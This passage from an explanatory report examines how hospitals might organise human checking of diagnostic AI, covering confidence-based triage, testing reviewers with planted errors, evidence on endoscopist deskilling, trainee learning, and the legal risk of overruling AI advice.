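A hospital could use the AI's confidence scores to decide which cases need a specialist. In the larynx study, this would have sent all six slides on which the AI missed cancer to a specialist, because each had a low confidence score. However, the AI also labelled three slides of high-grade dysplasia as cancer, two of them with high confidence. The pathologists corrected all three, but the two high-confidence errors would have stood if nobody had checked confident suggestions.

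Nine slides are too few to show where a hospital should set the confidence threshold. A strict threshold lets fewer confident errors through but sends specialists nearly every slide. An AI can still assign a high confidence score to a slide it has completely misread.

AJMC describes a proposal for mammography in which radiologists read only the cases where the AI is uncertain, and the AI decides the others alone. Radiologists' expertise can't protect patients when the AI is confident but wrong, because no radiologist reads those cases.

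Several of the six larynx slides were difficult because the tissue was damaged or badly cut, and specialists may do little better than juniors on such samples. A hospital should therefore check that its specialists are more accurate on the cases it plans to send them, not just in general.

### Choosing reviewers by testing them

If rank is a poor guide, an alternative is to plant errors in the AI's suggestions and choose the people who catch the most. The PERFORMS scheme already does something similar for reading without AI. Readers judge mammograms with known answers and then, according to AuntMinnie, see how their results compare with everyone else's. Adding AI suggestions, some of them wrong, would test how often readers catch the AI's errors.

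The difficulty is that a short test measures individuals badly. Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70%. A standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ cases (the Wilson interval) is

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 .$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $n = 20$, this gives a range of about 48% to 85%, so the reviewer may catch only about half of the AI's errors or the great majority of them.

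Rankings are even less reliable. If ten reviewers all had a true catch rate of 70%, the top scorer on a test with 20 errors would typically catch about 17 and the bottom scorer about 11, so a manager who picked the top scorer would be rewarding luck. If one reviewer's true rate were 75% and another's 60%, the weaker one would still score at least as well in about one test in five.

The hospital would need about 150 planted errors per reviewer to have an 80% chance of detecting that 15-point difference. If 5% of suggestions were wrong, each reviewer would have to read 3,000 cases. That would take about 21 hours if each case took 25 seconds, the time Taib's readers spent on an unmarked mammogram. If 30% of suggestions were wrong, each reviewer would need to read only 500 cases, which would take about three and a half hours, but so many errors would soon make reviewers suspicious.

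Short tests can still identify some reviewers who need more training or supervision. If a reviewer catches only 5 of 20 errors, the interval for their true catch rate is 11% to 47%, which is low enough to justify either. Short tests can also compare groups or arrangements, because results from many reviewers can be pooled. For example, a hospital could find out whether its juniors catch more errors when they make their own judgment before seeing the AI's, without knowing which junior is best.

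The test also has to include correct suggestions, because a reviewer could otherwise catch every planted error by rejecting every suggestion when there are only two possible answers. The planted errors should resemble the AI's real ones, including lesions it fails to mark, since someone who is good at rejecting false marks may not be good at finding missed lesions.

Planting errors during real work would avoid the artificial setting, but the hospital would have to correct every planted error before it affected a patient. Planting 150 errors at five a month would also take two and a half years, and the reviewer's skill could change in that time.

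### Are there enough specialists?

Most of these arrangements need specialists, and there may not be enough of them. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports that general radiologists interpret the screening mammograms of about 70% of women. It describes a study by McCabe and colleagues in which 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists read mammograms with AI. If the AI flagged a mammogram as suspicious but the radiologist did not recall the woman, a breast specialist reviewed the case.

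With this help, the general radiologists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, about the same as the specialists' 4.76 with AI. So a few specialists may be able to support many generalists. But the generalists also recalled about 13 more women per 1,000 to find roughly one extra cancer, and McCabe works for the company that makes the software. The researchers had no data on false negatives or on cancers found between screenings, so they couldn't tell how often the generalists and the AI missed the same cancer.

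The general radiologists had a median of 19 years of experience, and the specialists had a median of 11. A hospital that chose reviewers by years of experience would have picked the generalists to check the specialists.

### Can routine AI use weaken experienced reviewers?

A hospital could also lose expertise among the specialists it already has. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to find polyps in the bowel. The 19 endoscopists averaged 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before and after the AI was introduced. During the later period, the AI was on some days and off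 on others.

| Period | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but advanced adenomas were too rare to rule out a decline. Rogelberg (2025) reports that the result surprised Romańczyk, who attributed it partly to over-reliance on AI.

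The main objection is that the study had no comparison centres without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and the new patients may have differed in ways the adjustment didn't capture.

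The results with the AI on strengthen this objection. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If nothing else had changed, the rate with AI should have been about 36%, but it was 25.3%. Worse unaided performance can't explain this unless the endoscopists also became worse at working with the AI. A change in the patients would lower the detection rate both with and without AI.

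Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials exaggerated the AI's benefit because endoscopists in the comparison groups had already become less careful when working without it. That could be true, but it doesn't explain why the rate with AI was no higher than the rate before anyone used AI.

"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word, because people with decades of practice may have got used to waiting for the software's marks. They are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma within three months. The habit of waiting could disappear more quickly than lost knowledge would return, so a test after several weeks without AI would help show which explanation is right.

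The wider evidence is thin. Sánchez classes this kind of finding as a signal, meaning it needs further testing. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a different colonoscopy study, calls that study's results reassuring. The Polish study measured only whether endoscopists found adenomas on their own, not whether they caught the AI's errors. But the two are connected, because finding something the AI has missed depends on searching without its help. If the hypothetical senior's unaided accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, the catch rate would fall from about 77% to 68%, even if the senior deferred to the AI no more than before.

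Regular tests without AI would be a cheap precaution, because they would also keep specialists in practice.

### How can trainees learn to catch errors?

Today's specialists learned to read images before they had AI. Trainees who always see AI suggestions may never learn how good their own judgement is, because they can't tell which correct answers they would have reached alone. Budzyń and colleagues studied only experienced endoscopists and called for research on less experienced ones.

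Recent practice at the task seems to matter more than long service, judging by the newly qualified pathologists who made the fewest errors on liver cancers. Trainees therefore probably need to judge many cases alone and then see the right answers. Recording a first judgement makes them judge alone, and they can learn from the escalated cases if seniors explain how they settled each dispute. In the invented example, the junior makes 300 mistakes alone, and 270 of them reach a senior because the AI disagrees. The junior would never hear about the other 30, which is a reason to add cases with known answers, as PERFORMS does.

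If a hospital sends every difficult case to a specialist, its juniors see mostly easy ones and may not be ready to replace the specialists who retire. Juniors could instead judge some of the difficult cases first, with a specialist making the final decision. This would take some extra time but wouldn't add to the risk for patients.

Nobody has shown how many unaided cases a trainee needs before AI helps their learning more than it harms it. A hospital could start by testing trainees without AI at regular intervals and delaying routine AI use for those who aren't improving.

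### The legal risk of disagreeing

A reviewer who can spot an error also has to be willing to overrule the AI. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (November 2026) reported that mock jurors judged radiologists more harshly if they had rejected an AI's correct warning. Michael Bernstein's team did the research and published it in *NEJM AI*. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) described it more than a year before Bettelheim's article.

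The researchers randomly assigned members of the public to one of five versions of a malpractice case. In one version, nobody used AI. The other four varied whether the AI had detected the abnormality and whether participants learned its error rates. When the AI had flagged an abnormality that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient if it was a brain bleed and 78.7% if it was lung cancer. Both percentages were higher than when the AI had also missed the abnormality. Fewer participants sided with the patient if they knew how often the AI was wrong.

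In all these cases, the reviewer was wrong to overrule the AI. They leave out reviewers who correctly reject a false alarm, because those patients usually have no injury to sue over. But the reviewer doesn't know in advance which kind of case it is. Rejecting a mark carries a legal risk, while accepting it usually means only another test. Bernstein worries that doctors will order unnecessary scans for this reason, and two of the radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel compelled to do so.

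A later experiment suggests that judging first may also protect reviewers legally. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, nearly 300 mock jurors considered a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. About 75% faulted the radiologist if they had read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% if they had read it both before and after. The patient's injury was the same in both versions, so this is evidence about blame, not accuracy. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that hospitals face a trade-off because reading each scan twice takes longer.

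The effect isn't limited to American jurors. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated a US experiment and added German participants in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). The original experiment appeared in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). In Germany, court-appointed medical experts have great influence over malpractice decisions. Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommended dose of chemotherapy, then rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

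| AI's recommendation | Doctor's response | US public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose | Accepted | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose | Rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 |

Doctors who rejected a standard recommendation received the lowest ratings, but they had also departed from standard care. Averaging the rows separates the two effects. Among the US public, accepting the AI's advice added about 0.4 points to the rating, and giving the standard dose added about 0.3. When the AI recommended something unusual, participants judged acceptance and rejection about equally reasonable. A reviewer who overrules an unusual recommendation in favour of standard care may therefore have less to fear than the mock-jury results imply.

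Legal risk still affects who should do the checking. A junior reviewer who doubts an AI's mark on an image may accept it because disagreeing feels dangerous, and even a confident specialist may order a test that seems pointless. Bettelheim reports that the American Medical Association has called for laws to shield clinicians when AI products harm patients. Hospitals can act before such laws pass by letting any reviewer send a disputed mark to a second person, who judges the image before seeing what the AI or the first reviewer said. The second opinion takes a few minutes, usually less time than an unnecessary scan.
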